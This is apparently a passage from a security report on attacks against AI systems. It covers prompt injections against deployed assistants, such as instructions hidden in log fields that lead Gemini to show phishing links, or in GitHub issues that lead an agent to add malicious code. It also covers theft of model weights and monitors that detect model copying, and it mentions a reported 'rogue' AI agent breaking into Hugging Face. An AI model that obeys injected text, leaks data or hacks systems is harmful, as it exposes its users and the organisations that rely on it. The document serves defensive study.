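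Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to take data from a production AI system. That seems too strong, because Willison lists more than a dozen earlier demonstrations against products such as ChatGPT, Slack and Google Bard. Aim Labs makes the narrower claim that EchoLeak was the first such attack to work on a widely used product without any specific action from the user and without limits on which data could leak.

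In August 2026, after Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported another set of Copilot flaws that could leak sensitive data. The security company Varonis had discovered them, and Microsoft had patched them.

### Instructions hidden in logs

Google's Gemini Cloud Assist explains log entries to the people who run systems on Google's cloud. *The Trifecta*, by the security company Tenable, describes a test in which researchers sent a request to a cloud service they had set up as a mock victim. The request carried instructions in the field where a browser identifies itself. When the researchers, acting as the victim, asked Gemini to explain the log entry for the request, the answer included a phishing link. The display hid the injected text unless the user expanded the details.

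Tenable's log test showed that an outsider could put a deceptive link in front of an administrator, but it did not show a leak of cloud data. Tenable argued that a leak should also be possible, because Gemini had permission to look up a customer's cloud resources and could put the results into a link. The administrator would still have had to click the link.

In a separate advisory, *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, Tenable rated the risk as medium. Tenable reported the flaw in December 2024, and Google said in March 2025 that it had fixed it. Gemini's log summaries no longer contain clickable links. Tenable mentions no real attack.

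Hostile log text can do damage even when an assistant has no way to send data out. Pandey and Bhujang measured how often such text led a model to misjudge an attack. They tested 48 conditions, combining four kinds of injected text, four levels of defence and three tasks: labelling a log entry, summarising it and recommending a response. They used synthetic logs and tested only GPT-4o mini, a small model that was already old at the time.

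On average, the injected text succeeded 26.6 per cent of the time with no defence and 11.8 per cent with the strongest one, which marked log fields as untrusted and limited the model to fixed answers. These averages include two kinds of text that rarely or never worked. For the other two kinds, the published figures give averages of about 50 per cent with no defence and 24 per cent with the strongest. These higher averages are more relevant when an attacker can choose what to write.

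Summaries were the weakest point. Text that imitated the structure of the log and added a false conclusion succeeded in 96 per cent of undefended summaries and 38 per cent of those with the strongest defence. The model usually left the attack out or played it down, and rarely called it harmless outright, so a check for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of these failures. The study did not test whether log text could cause a leak. A newer model might do much better or fail in different ways.

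### A list of permitted sites that permitted everything

Many security teams use Splunk's software to search their logs. Its AI Toolkit can run AI agents and has a list of the outside domains they may contact. Splunk (2026) disclosed in June that the default list did not restrict the agents' requests. A user without administrator or "power" rights could make the toolkit contact an attacker-controlled server, possibly sending data with the request.

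Splunk rated the flaw medium severity, 4.3 out of 10. The rating assumes that the attacker already has an account and that only a limited amount of confidential information would leak. Splunk did not describe the flaw as a prompt injection, but if hostile text had taken control of an agent with the same freedom to send requests, the default list would not have stopped the agent either. This would matter most for an agent that reads logs from public systems.

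A Splunk employee found the flaw, and version 5.7.4 fixes it. Customers who can't upgrade can write their own list of approved domains. They also need to check that enforcement is on, because the toolkit ignores the list when it's off. NVD's *CVE-2026-20265 Detail* (2026), the US government's record of the flaw, classifies it as an insecure default. Neither this record nor Splunk's advisory mentions a real attack.

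### Attacks outside the laboratory

Microsoft's researchers found injection attempts in public GitHub projects that use AI agents from several vendors. In one attempt, an issue that looked like a feature request led an agent to add malicious code to a project's documentation. If a maintainer had accepted the change, the code could have stolen login tokens from visitors to the documentation site. The attempt took place in a copy of the project, and Microsoft believes the person responsible was testing which instructions worked.

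Google looked for prompt injections on public web pages and found a small number that aimed to steal data, most of them unsophisticated. SecurityWeek reports that Google searched saved copies of web pages for known patterns, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false alarms. Many of the injections were pranks, attempts to improve search rankings or requests for AI agents to stay away. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* reports that Google saw no significant use of the data-theft methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

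That is only weak evidence about security assistants. A search of public web pages can't find instructions in private emails, company logs or private code, and a search for known patterns may miss new wording. An attacker targeting a particular company would also have little reason to put the instructions on a public page.

### Filters and warnings

The simplest remedies are meant to keep the model from following hostile text. A vendor can put a classifier in front of the model, as Microsoft did, or label outside text as untrusted and tell the model not to follow instructions in it. These measures can block crude attempts without removing any of the assistant's functions.

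They are much less reliable against someone who keeps trying. Willison notes that vendors often claim to catch about 95 per cent of attacks. If an attacker sends 20 differently worded emails and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

In practice the attempts would not be independent, and a burst of blocked emails might alert the defender. But an attacker may be able to test emails first on a copy of the filter, made or downloaded in the ways described earlier. Gavish (2026), of Google's security team, writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that a company can't solve indirect prompt injection once and move on.

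Labels have a similar weakness, because the model still reads the hostile text and may follow it. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, labelling the log fields and warning the model about them reduced the average attack success rate from 26.6 to 17.3 per cent.

### Fewer privileges and no secrets within reach

Taking away access works even when the model follows the attacker's instructions. An AI code reviewer could be allowed to read the proposed change and write one comment, but not to run commands. Guan recommends listing the few tools an agent may use, because a list of forbidden tools will probably miss a tool that does the same job as one on the list. Microsoft advises operators to give each workflow its own key with the fewest permissions possible, and to watch for unusual use of that key.

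Restricting an assistant's permissions makes it less capable. A reviewer that can't run code can't test whether a suspected flaw is real. An assistant that can search only one team's logs may lose track of an intruder who moves to another team's machines. An operator could grant wider access for a single investigation and then withdraw it, but someone would have to manage those permissions, and an urgent investigation might have to wait for them.

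Credentials are easier than data to remove from the agent's environment. The agent's software needs a key to call the model, but the commands that the model runs do not. A separate program on another machine can hold the key and make the calls, so that no command can read the key. This adds a component to maintain, and the program must not expose the key in an error message or a log. The separation also has to cover every tool. Both the Copilot filter and Anthropic's isolation blocked one route to the credentials but left another open.

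An AI security assistant may have access to a lot of data worth stealing even if it holds no passwords. It can't summarise an incident without reading the incident's records, so it needs access to some private data.

### Fixed destinations

An operator can also limit where the assistant sends data. Willison observes that most vendors fix these flaws by blocking the route by which data leaves, as Google did when it removed clickable links from log summaries. Losing the links was a small inconvenience for administrators. A strict list of permitted sites is a greater one, because investigators often need to look up unfamiliar domains, and someone has to update the list when a service changes its address.

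A list of approved domains may also be too coarse. EchoLeak used an approved Microsoft service to reach an unapproved server, and the Copilot Agent attack used GitHub itself. A safer rule would also restrict what the assistant may send and who can read it. For example, an AI code reviewer could send its findings to a private page for maintainers, where a leaked key would be less dangerous than in a public comment. Outside contributors would then have to wait for a maintainer to pass on the feedback.

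The restriction has to cover the assistant's own requests as well as its displayed answers. In a related test of Gemini's browsing tool, Tenable found that Google had blocked leaks through images and links, but the tool could still send a mock victim's private information to Tenable's server by requesting a web address that contained it. Google has since blocked this kind of leak when the instructions come from outside text.

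Monitoring the company's network may not reveal such a leak. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes Shadowleak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that worked when a user had connected the agent to Gmail. The agent sent the data in a request from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and company might have had no record of it. The researchers who discovered the attack reported that it succeeded in all their repeated tests.

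### Separating reading from acting

A stronger design uses two models. The first reads the hostile text but has no tools and no access to private data. The second can use tools but never receives the text. Ordinary software passes the first model's answers to the second only if they are in a fixed form.

For a suspicious email, the first model might return one of three verdicts and a severity from 1 to 5, which allows 15 possible messages. An attacker who completely controlled the first model could choose which message to send, but none is an instruction to search a mailbox or contact a server. The second model could then open a ticket or quarantine the email, following rules the operator wrote in advance.

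The attacker could still cause a wrong verdict. In the log study, one kind of injected text got a third of malicious entries labelled harmless even with fixed answers. Separation therefore protects private data better than it protects the accuracy of the verdict, and an operator should not let a "harmless" verdict from the first model automatically close a serious alert.

Fixed answers also leave out details that an investigation may need. If the second model has to block a domain, it needs the domain's name, which the attacker chose. The software can check that the name is formatted as a domain before passing it on, but it can't check a paragraph explaining how an intrusion happened in the same way. That paragraph can go to a human analyst as plain text, without links or images, but giving it to the second model would expose that model to text the attacker may have influenced.

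### Human approval

The last remedy is to have a person approve an action before it happens. This works best when the request shows exactly what the assistant will send and who will receive it. It is much less useful if the person sees only a general description, or can't see the text that influenced the model. The user who assigned the task to GitHub's Copilot Agent was involved in the process but could not see the harmful instructions. EchoLeak would not have triggered an approval step for sending messages, because the data left when the browser displayed the answer.

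Approval also takes time. If an assistant handles 400 alerts a day and takes three actions on each, approving each action in ten seconds would take a person 3 hours and 20 minutes a day. Ten seconds is probably too short to check a command properly. The AI Now Institute argues that constant approval defeats the purpose of automation, and that people tend to trust automated suggestions and pay less attention as requests pile up. Staff without security training may not recognise a dangerous request.

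Anthropic tries to reduce this "prompt fatigue" in Claude Code by letting users approve safe commands they use often in advance. Users can then focus on unusual requests, but a command that is safe in one situation may expose a secret in another. It would make sense for a security assistant to run searches without approval but require it before sending anything outside the company, provided the searches can't contact outside servers.

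## Taking the model from a device or a server

An attacker can also take a model's weights directly from a file or a computer's memory. Unlike a surrogate trained on the model's answers, stolen weights reproduce all of the model's behavior, including rare mistakes and planted backdoors, and the vendor never sees a query.

Stealing a large model is far cheaper than training one. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cites a training cost of 78 million dollars for GPT-4. Someone with the weights of such a model would need only its design, which the weights may reveal, and the computing power to run it. A stolen malware detector costs almost nothing to run, but the thief also needs its detection threshold and the software that turns a file into features. If the detector runs on customers' machines, the model, threshold and software usually come in the same package.

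### Models on customers' machines

In 2019, researchers who examined an installed copy of Cylance's antivirus product found that it revealed its scoring of files. Larger studies of models on devices have mostly covered phone apps. In *SoK*, Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) collected about 210,000 Android apps and found 16,500 models, about 3,000 of them distinct. They could read 48.81 per cent of all the models, and 33.83 per cent of the distinct ones, without breaking any protection. The share of readable models had grown since 2020.

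The gap between the two percentages suggests that developers reuse unprotected models more than protected ones. On average, each unprotected model appeared in about eight apps, compared with about four for each protected model. Many of the unprotected models may be general-purpose ones that developers downloaded, so the figures could overstate how often a company leaves its own valuable model exposed.

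Encrypting a model takes little effort. On a Pixel 6 phone, Nayan and colleagues decrypted a 1 MB file in 0.02 seconds. But some apps contain both the encrypted model and its key, and every app has to decrypt the model in memory before using it. An earlier tool, ModelXtractor, copied models from memory despite three layers of encryption.

Nayan and colleagues tried this tool on ten encrypted models and did not recover a complete, usable copy of any of them. Some apps blocked the tool or never loaded the model, and others required a local bank account or a phone number from a particular country. The tool also had trouble finding where a model began and ended in memory. Only the last problem would be much of an obstacle with an antivirus product, because anyone who buys it can make it scan a file.

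*NeuroDeX* (2025) cites a study with a very different result. In that study, 41 per cent of apps left their models unprotected, and researchers could extract models from 66 per cent of the others. Together, these two groups make up about 80 per cent of the apps. The two studies tested different apps, and ten models are too few to estimate a success rate.

SafetyCore, a Google component that checks for sensitive images on Android phones, is closer to a security product. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) recovered its model from the stored files without running the software. The paper also explains that encrypting the file or downloading the model afresh for each use would not have been enough to protect the model, because someone with full control of the phone can intercept it as the software loads it. Most software that runs such models is open source, which makes the moment of loading easier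 to find.

A thief may still not know what inputs a stolen model takes or what its outputs mean. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) describes a tool, DeMistify, that avoids this problem by reusing the app's own code to run the model. It worked on 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps. Some developers compile their models into machine code, which is harder to read than an ordinary model file. Another tool, REDLC, turned 92.6 per cent of 244 compiled models back into a form that standard software can run.

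These tools were built for phone models, and a desktop antivirus engine may use a private format that they can't read. But a vendor usually ships the same detector to every customer, so a thief needs to extract it only once. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (2026) warns that an attacker can use a model from one device to prepare attacks on others. The thief can get a copy by buying a licence, without breaking into a customer's computer.

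### Servers and stolen credentials

A vendor can keep the model on its own servers, but a server needs readable weights in memory while it answers requests. An outsider who exploits a flaw in the serving software to run commands on the machine may be able to read those weights. Some older model formats can also contain code that runs when a server loads the file, so a tampered model from outside could give an attacker access to a server that holds the vendor's own models.

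Stored copies may be easier to steal. Developers save the weights repeatedly during training and keep backups, and one wrong setting can make a storage folder public. RAND points out that comprehensive security elsewhere doesn't help if a less secure copy exists.

An intruder with an employee's password or access key may not need a flaw in the server, because the storage system treats the download as legitimate. The attack can start on a computer that doesn't store the model. RAND notes that the breach of LastPass, a password manager, began on an employee's personal computer. The attacker used a flaw in a media program for which a fix had been available for more than two years. An AI assistant that leaks its keys, as in the cases described earlier, could give an attacker a similar way in.

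A company that stores many developers' models is an obvious target. Udinmwen (2026), in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*, reports that a "rogue" AI agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share models, and that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, helped contain it. CBS News' *Shocking details of OpenAI models' Hugging Face hack* (2026) also attributes the hack to OpenAI's models. These reports are evidence that an AI agent can break into a company that stores models, but not that this agent stole any weights. Many models on the site are free to download, so private models and access keys would be more valuable to steal.

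### Insiders

Employees can take a model without breaking in, and so can partners who have a copy for their own use. Meta's first Llama model leaked in 2023 after the company shared it with approved researchers. In 2024, Mistral said a customer's employee had leaked one of its models. RAND cites both cases and calls such leaks irreversible.

The best-known prosecution of an AI company's employee involved trade secrets other than model weights. In *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the US Department of Justice announced in January 2026 that a jury had convicted Linwei Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Ding had copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal account while working for Google and building ties with two technology companies in China.

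The documents described Google's custom AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, its networking cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. They could have helped a competitor build a data centre for training large models. Neither the announcement nor the 2024 indictment mentions any model's weights.

The announcement is also out of date. In August 2026 the judge threw out all seven espionage counts but upheld the trade-secret verdict, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that the trial had produced no sign that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in the Chinese government, only that Ding had come to want to make money from them.

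Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reports that the defence argued Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. The court sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding must also pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Ding is appealing. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the US State Department has sanctioned Ding's business network.

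### Side channels

A side channel is a physical trace of a computation, such as its timing or power use, that reveals something about the data inside. For example, a layer that connects 500 inputs to 500 outputs needs 250,000 multiplications, and one that connects 1,000 to 1,000 needs a million. If the second layer takes about four times as long, an attacker who can time each layer can estimate its size.

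Power use can reveal the weights themselves, because a chip draws slightly different amounts of power when it processes different numbers. The attacker guesses a weight, predicts how power use should vary over many known inputs, and keeps the guess that best fits the measurements. An attacker may also be able to read the traffic between a computer's main processor and its graphics processor. Nayan and colleagues describe an attack that recovered a whole model from this traffic when it was unencrypted.

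Most of the side-channel attacks in their survey recover only some of this, often just the model's design. Knowing the design may be of limited use, since a surrogate can work well with a different one. The attacker also has to get close to the target, for instance by running a program on the same machine or attaching equipment to it.

Nayan and colleagues tested DeepSniffer, a program that works out a network's layers from its memory traffic. They reproduced its published laboratory results, but it failed on the models they had collected from real apps because the log files were incompatible. In their tests, the energy used with a standard image classifier rose 67-fold, from 0.45 joules before the attack to 29.98 after it. That is still only about 0.05 per cent of the energy in a typical phone battery, so a phone's owner would probably not notice.

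### Trusted hardware

Encryption protects a stored model only if the thief can't get the key. A vendor can keep the key in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the processor that even the operating system can't read. If the model also runs there, its decrypted weights never enter ordinary memory.

On phones and other small devices, these environments are usually slow and short of memory. Some designs therefore run only the most sensitive layers inside them and the rest on the graphics processor, but the data passing between the two can reveal information about the model. One such design, ShadowNet, disguises the weights it sends outside. Nayan and colleagues got it to work on the models from its original paper, but setting it up took a lot of manual work and they could not test it on models from real apps.

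Confidential computing applies the same idea to servers. The processor encrypts the program's memory and signs an attestation, a statement of which software it is running. The vendor's key server checks the attestation and sends the key that decrypts the weights only if the software is the approved version. A cloud company can then run the model without being able to read it. In 2024, the experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly saw this as an important next step, but RAND judged it not yet ready for production use.

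In 2025, researchers published several attacks on this protection that require opening the server. One of them, Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and two British universities, used a device costing about $50 that sat between the processor and an older type of memory. The device secretly redirected memory addresses, which gave access to protected data on Intel and AMD systems.

TEE.fail, led by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, worked on newer memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. The processors always encrypted the same data at the same address in the same way, so repeated patterns in the memory traffic could reveal secrets. The researchers recovered keys that sign attestations, which an attacker could use to make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one. The vendor's key server would then send that machine the key to the weights.

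Intel and AMD responded that their products were not designed to stop physical attacks. Confidential computing can still protect weights from someone who breaks in over the internet. It is much weaker against a dishonest data-centre employee, and weaker still on a machine in a customer's own office.

### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels for the weights of leading AI models. Each level includes the measures of the ones below it.

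| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multifactor authentication and basic encryption |
| SL2 | Most professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, keys in a management system, records of sensitive access |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Access only through software that hinders copying, approval by more than one person |
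| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing traffic, no personal devices nearby |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network and supervised access for everyone |

The levels also call for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a RAND co-author's company, counts 38 distinct ways to attack the weights. RAND warns that extra protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere.

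The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about whether a company had to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer. As a compromise, RAND suggests letting more people use the weights, but only through software that makes copying hard. Researchers could then run experiments without being able to download the model, though some research would become slower or impossible.

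RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes the SL5 Task Force, which is developing prototypes for a standard that companies could adopt.

AI companies rarely say which of RAND's levels they meet. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. The speaker stressed that this was a personal estimate, which no public statement confirmed.

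Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had adopted its own security standard, ASL-3, for Claude Opus 4. It said the standard was aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers and did not cover sophisticated insiders. ASL-3 therefore doesn't fully correspond to SL3, which is meant to stop insiders as well as criminal groups.

RAND's security levels are poorly suited to malware detectors installed on customers' computers. SL2 requires weights to be stored only on servers, so these detectors can't meet it, however well the vendor protects its offices. The vendor could install a small model and keep a larger one on its servers for difficult files. Someone who stole the model from a customer's computer would then get only the small one, but customers would have weaker protection offline and would have to send some files to the vendor.

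### Limiting outgoing traffic

A large model takes time to copy over a network, and an operator can lengthen that time by limiting how fast data leaves the servers. At 10 kilobytes a second, a one-terabyte model would take

1,000,000,000,000 bytes / 10,000 bytes per second = 100,000,000 seconds ≈ 3.2 years

while a ten-megabyte malware detector would take

10,000,000 bytes / 10,000 bytes per second = 1,000 seconds ≈ 17 minutes

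A thief may be able to shorten these times by cutting each weight from 16 bits to 4, which would reduce the three years to less than ten months. Many language models still work reasonably well after this change.

The limit also has to be high enough to serve customers. If a chatbot sends each user 50 tokens a second and a token takes about 4 bytes, 10 kilobytes a second is enough for only 50 users at once. Serving 10,000 users at once takes 2 megabytes a second. A thief who used all of that capacity could remove a terabyte in less than six days, but customers would stop getting answers and someone would notice. A thief who used only 1 per cent of it to avoid attention would need about 19 months.

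Some of RAND's experts considered these limits extremely useful and easy to combine with normal service, while others called them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Judged by data volumes, the limits suit a very large model with few users, or an internal research system that has little reason to send data out.

A speed limit does little to protect a small detector. To make stealing a ten-megabyte detector take three years, the server would have to send no more than one byte every ten seconds, which is too slow for almost any service. Restricting the form of the answers helps more. If the server can send only "malicious" or "clean", an intruder who controls it can leak one bit per answer. The detector contains 80 million bits, so at 1,000 answers a second the theft would take about 22 hours instead of 17 minutes. Many of those answers would also be wrong, which could alert customers.

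Neither kind of limit stops someone who copies the weights to a disk and carries it out of the building, so the same machines also need physical security.

### Why monitoring can miss a model file

Many companies use data-loss monitoring, which checks outgoing files and messages for confidential information. It often looks for recognisable content, such as card numbers, marked documents or exact copies of known files. A file of weights is mostly numbers, with no telltale words. The monitor could recognise an exact copy, but compressing or encrypting the file changes its contents completely.

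The size of the transfer may not reveal the theft. A ten-megabyte detector is no larger than many slide presentations. A terabyte is much harder to hide, but a company that trains large models may move files of that size between its own storage systems every day. The destination may also look normal if the thief uses the same cloud service as the company.

Ding's case involved documents, but it shows that monitoring can record a theft without stopping it. The US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024) states that Google monitored and logged certain data transfers. Ding copied text into a notes program, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded more than 500 of them to a personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. The indictment says this method helped him avoid immediate detection.

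Google noticed an upload in December 2023 and questioned Ding, who signed a statement that all copies were gone. Three weeks later, Google learned that Ding had presented to investors as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up. Only after that did Google search its records and find the earlier uploads, the oldest from 19 months before. The logs were useful as evidence, but Ding had already downloaded the files to a personal computer.

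A vendor can monitor access to the stored weights instead of trying to recognise them as they leave. It could raise an alert whenever any program other than the serving software opens the file, which would work even if the thief encrypted the copy afterwards. This is practical for a finished detector stored on a few servers. During development, however, researchers and training programs open the weights all the time, so the vendor would need a separate list of approved uses and someone to check the exceptions.

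## Defences against copying by query

Someone can copy a model through its answers even when its weights are secure. A vendor can put less information in each answer, watch for customers who seem to be copying the model, give those customers altered answers, or mark the model so that the vendor can recognise a copy later.

### Revealing less

The simplest defence is to return a label instead of a score, but researchers disagree about how much this protects a large model. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) copied networks that recognise handwritten digits and traffic signs. Hiding the scores had almost no effect on how often the copy agreed with the original, though it made the copy less useful for creating inputs that fool the original.

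Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues (*HODA*, 2022) found a much larger effect when they copied two photo classifiers using 50,000 photographs from another collection. Without scores, the copy's agreement with the original fell from 80 to 72 per cent for the classifier with ten categories and from 65 to 35 per cent for the one with a hundred.

The choice of queries may explain part of the difference. If someone sends a picture of a teapot to a classifier of animals and vehicles, the label "cat" reveals little, while the full list of scores shows how the model rates the picture in every category. A malware detector has only two categories, and copies of antivirus products built from labels alone have agreed with the originals about 97 per cent of the time or more. I expect hiding the score to slow down someone copying a detector, but not stop them.

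Rounding the score is a compromise between returning it in full and returning only a label. A score with two decimals can carry about 6.7 bits, and a choice of "low", "medium" or "high" at most 1.6. An analyst can still use the three bands to decide which alerts to read first, but customers can no longer set their own thresholds. The bands also give a copier two boundaries to search for instead of one. If the vendor publishes the scores at which the bands begin, the copier can use the second boundary to work out the scale of a linear filter's weights, which can't be determined from labels alone.

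*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) lists Google and Microsoft services that returned the exact leaf at which a decision tree had stopped. Attackers could use these leaves to copy the tree, especially if the service also answered queries with missing features. A vendor can stop returning the leaf and reject incomplete queries with little effect on most customers.

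Explanations are harder to withhold. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) notes that restricting what a model returns makes the model less useful. An analyst who can't see why a filter quarantined an invoice will take longer to correct a mistake. A vendor could show explanations to the customer's security staff but not to senders, and choose them from a short list of reasons instead of giving numbers. This wouldn't help if a customer is the one copying the model.

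### Noticing the copying

A monitor can look for signs that a customer is choosing queries in order to learn about the model. Juuti and colleagues' monitor, PRADA, uses the distances between queries:

1. For each new query, PRADA finds the most similar stored query from the same customer that received the same label, and records the distance between the two.
2. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards the extreme values and tests how closely the rest follow a normal curve. The result, W, is between 0 and 1, and a low value means a poor fit.
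3. If W is below a threshold, PRADA raises an alarm.

Distances between natural inputs tend to follow a roughly normal curve. Copying programs often create queries by changing earlier ones by a fixed amount, which makes many of the distances between their queries the same and produces a spike in the curve.

On the digit classifier, PRADA caught two attacks of this kind after 120 to 140 queries, with no false alarms. It needed 5,560 queries to catch an attack that began with random images. On traffic signs, PRADA missed one of four attacks when the threshold was low enough to avoid false alarms. A higher threshold caught that attack but caused many false alarms for a simulated car that sent several pictures of each sign as it approached. The paper's abstract reports no false alarms, which is true only for some settings.

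Security products would probably have the same problem. A spam campaign can send a mail filter thousands of nearly identical messages, and a software company may scan a slightly different version of its program every day.

PRADA also has trouble detecting copiers who use ordinary inputs. Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*, therefore compare a customer's queries with the model's training data. Their monitor, VarDetect, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input into a few numbers and then roughly rebuilds the input from them. They train it to place the training data in one region and noisy versions of that data in another. VarDetect then measures how far the customer's last 100 queries lie from the training data.

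Pal and colleagues blocked customers who crossed VarDetect's threshold and measured the accuracy of the copies. When the attacker used unrelated photographs, the copy's accuracy fell from 94 to 7 per cent for a traffic-sign classifier and from 81 to 12 per cent for a clothing classifier. When the attacker used altered versions of genuine clothing images, it fell only from 85 to 76 per cent, probably because the attacker had learned a lot from realistic images before the account was blocked.

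HODA, the monitor designed by Sadeghzadeh and colleagues, measures how hard each query is for the model. The vendor saves several snapshots of the model during training and runs every query through all of them. If five snapshots label a file "clean, malicious, malicious, malicious, malicious", the label settles at the second snapshot. Labels for familiar inputs usually settle early, and labels for unfamiliar ones settle later. HODA counts how many of a customer's queries settle at each snapshot and compares the pattern with normal use. In this made-up example, each customer has sent 100 queries:

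| | Snapshot 1 | Snapshot 2 | Snapshot 3 | Snapshot 4 | Snapshot 5 | Distance from normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal use | 70 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Customer A | 64 | 15 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 0.001 |
| Customer B | 15 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 25 | 1.83 |

The distance is 1 minus the correlation between the two rows, so it ranges from 0 to 2. One of the real tests used a threshold of 0.044, which would flag customer B but not customer A.

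Sadeghzadeh and colleagues compared the three monitors on a photo classifier with ten categories:

| Monitor | Queries examined | False positive rate | Caught when the attacker used altered images | Caught when the attacker used photographs from another collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 100 | 0.01% | 0% | 0% |
| PRADA | 500 | 0.05% | 96.7% | 4.4% |
| VarDetect | 100 | 0.15% | 100% | 0.7% |
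| VarDetect | 500 | 0.13% | 100% | 73.8% |
| HODA, 11 snapshots | 100 | 0.02% | 100% | 100% |

The comparison favours HODA somewhat, because HODA's designers ran the test and drew the honest customers' photographs from the same collection as the training data. HODA also has to run 11 models for every query. An attacker can make any of these monitors less effective by mixing in ordinary queries. When nine in ten queries were ordinary photographs, HODA no longer reliably caught attackers who used another collection to copy this classifier, though these attackers needed ten times as many queries.

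Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *D-ADD*, use the protected model's own internal features. For each category, the vendor stores the mean and spread of these features in the training data. The monitor compares them with the same statistics for an account's most recent queries, usually 16 or 32 of them. With a single feature, the distance is

d = (difference between the means)² + (difference between the standard deviations)²

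Suppose the training data has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. An account whose queries have a mean of 5.2 and a standard deviation of 1.1 has a distance of 0.05, and one whose queries have a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 2 has a distance of 10. D-ADD adds up the distances for all the categories, giving more weight to categories that appear more often in the account's queries.

D-ADD returns a random answer if the total is too high. This reduced the accuracy of a copied ten-category photo classifier from 87 to 12 per cent, where random guessing would score 10. The defence worked equally well against an attack that used only labels. Across five classifiers, the protected model's own accuracy fell by at most 0.37 percentage points.

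The designers tested all four monitors on images, and the results may not carry over to malware or email. Mei and colleagues assume that honest customers' queries resemble the training data more than a copier's do. They argue that anyone with plenty of realistic data could train a model and would have no need to copy one. This argument is reasonable for a competitor, but an intruder may want to learn one product's mistakes and can get realistic malware from public collections.

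Honest customers can also send unusual queries. In two of three tests, VarDetect with a strict threshold raised alarms about users who submitted related images from categories missing from the training data. A company hit by a new malware family might look equally suspicious, just when it most needs correct answers.

*AI Model Extraction Attacks* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) reports that many monitors are designed on the assumption that a copier uses a single client, which makes them unreliable against coordinated attackers.

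### What an alarm is worth

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms, because few customers are copying anything. Suppose a service has a million accounts and 1 in 10,000 is copying the model. A monitor that catches 99 per cent of copiers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest customers gives these results:

| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | 100 | 99 |
| Honest | 999,900 | 9,999 |

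Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are correct, or about 1 in 100. If the vendor blocked every flagged account, it would cut off about 100 honest customers for each copier.

At HODA's measured false positive rate of 0.02 per cent, about 200 honest accounts would be flagged and a third of the alarms would be correct. But that rate is for a single check of 100 queries. A customer who sends 10,000 queries could go through 100 checks, and if the checks were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

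1 − (1 − 0.0002)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2%

If every customer sent that many queries, only about 1 alarm in 200 would be correct. In practice the checks would not be independent, because a customer with unusual files might trigger many alarms while most others trigger none. A vendor should therefore measure both how many honest customers a monitor flags in a year and how often it is wrong on one batch of queries.

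An alarm can still be useful if the response is mild. The vendor could stop showing scores to a flagged account, slow its answers or have someone review its history. The vendor should be much more reluctant to block a security customer, because the customer might lose protection during an attack.

### Spoiling the answers

Another approach is to make the answers worse training material. A service can distort its scores but leave the same label with the highest score, so that customers who only want the label notice nothing. An attacker can avoid the distortion by keeping only the label, as Mei and colleagues point out, and the defence then protects no better than hiding the scores.

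Changing the labels damages a copy more, but it also does more harm to honest customers, because a mail filter that did this would quarantine some of their harmless messages.

Random errors are also easy to remove. Suppose a service gives the wrong label 20 per cent of the time, choosing at random for each query. An attacker who sends the same input nine times and takes the most common answer will be wrong only about 2 per cent of the time. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove a general version of this. If copying an honest service takes q queries, and the altered service is wrong with a probability of at most ρ, which is below one half, then an attacker can succeed with

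8q / (1 − 2ρ)² × ln(q / δ)

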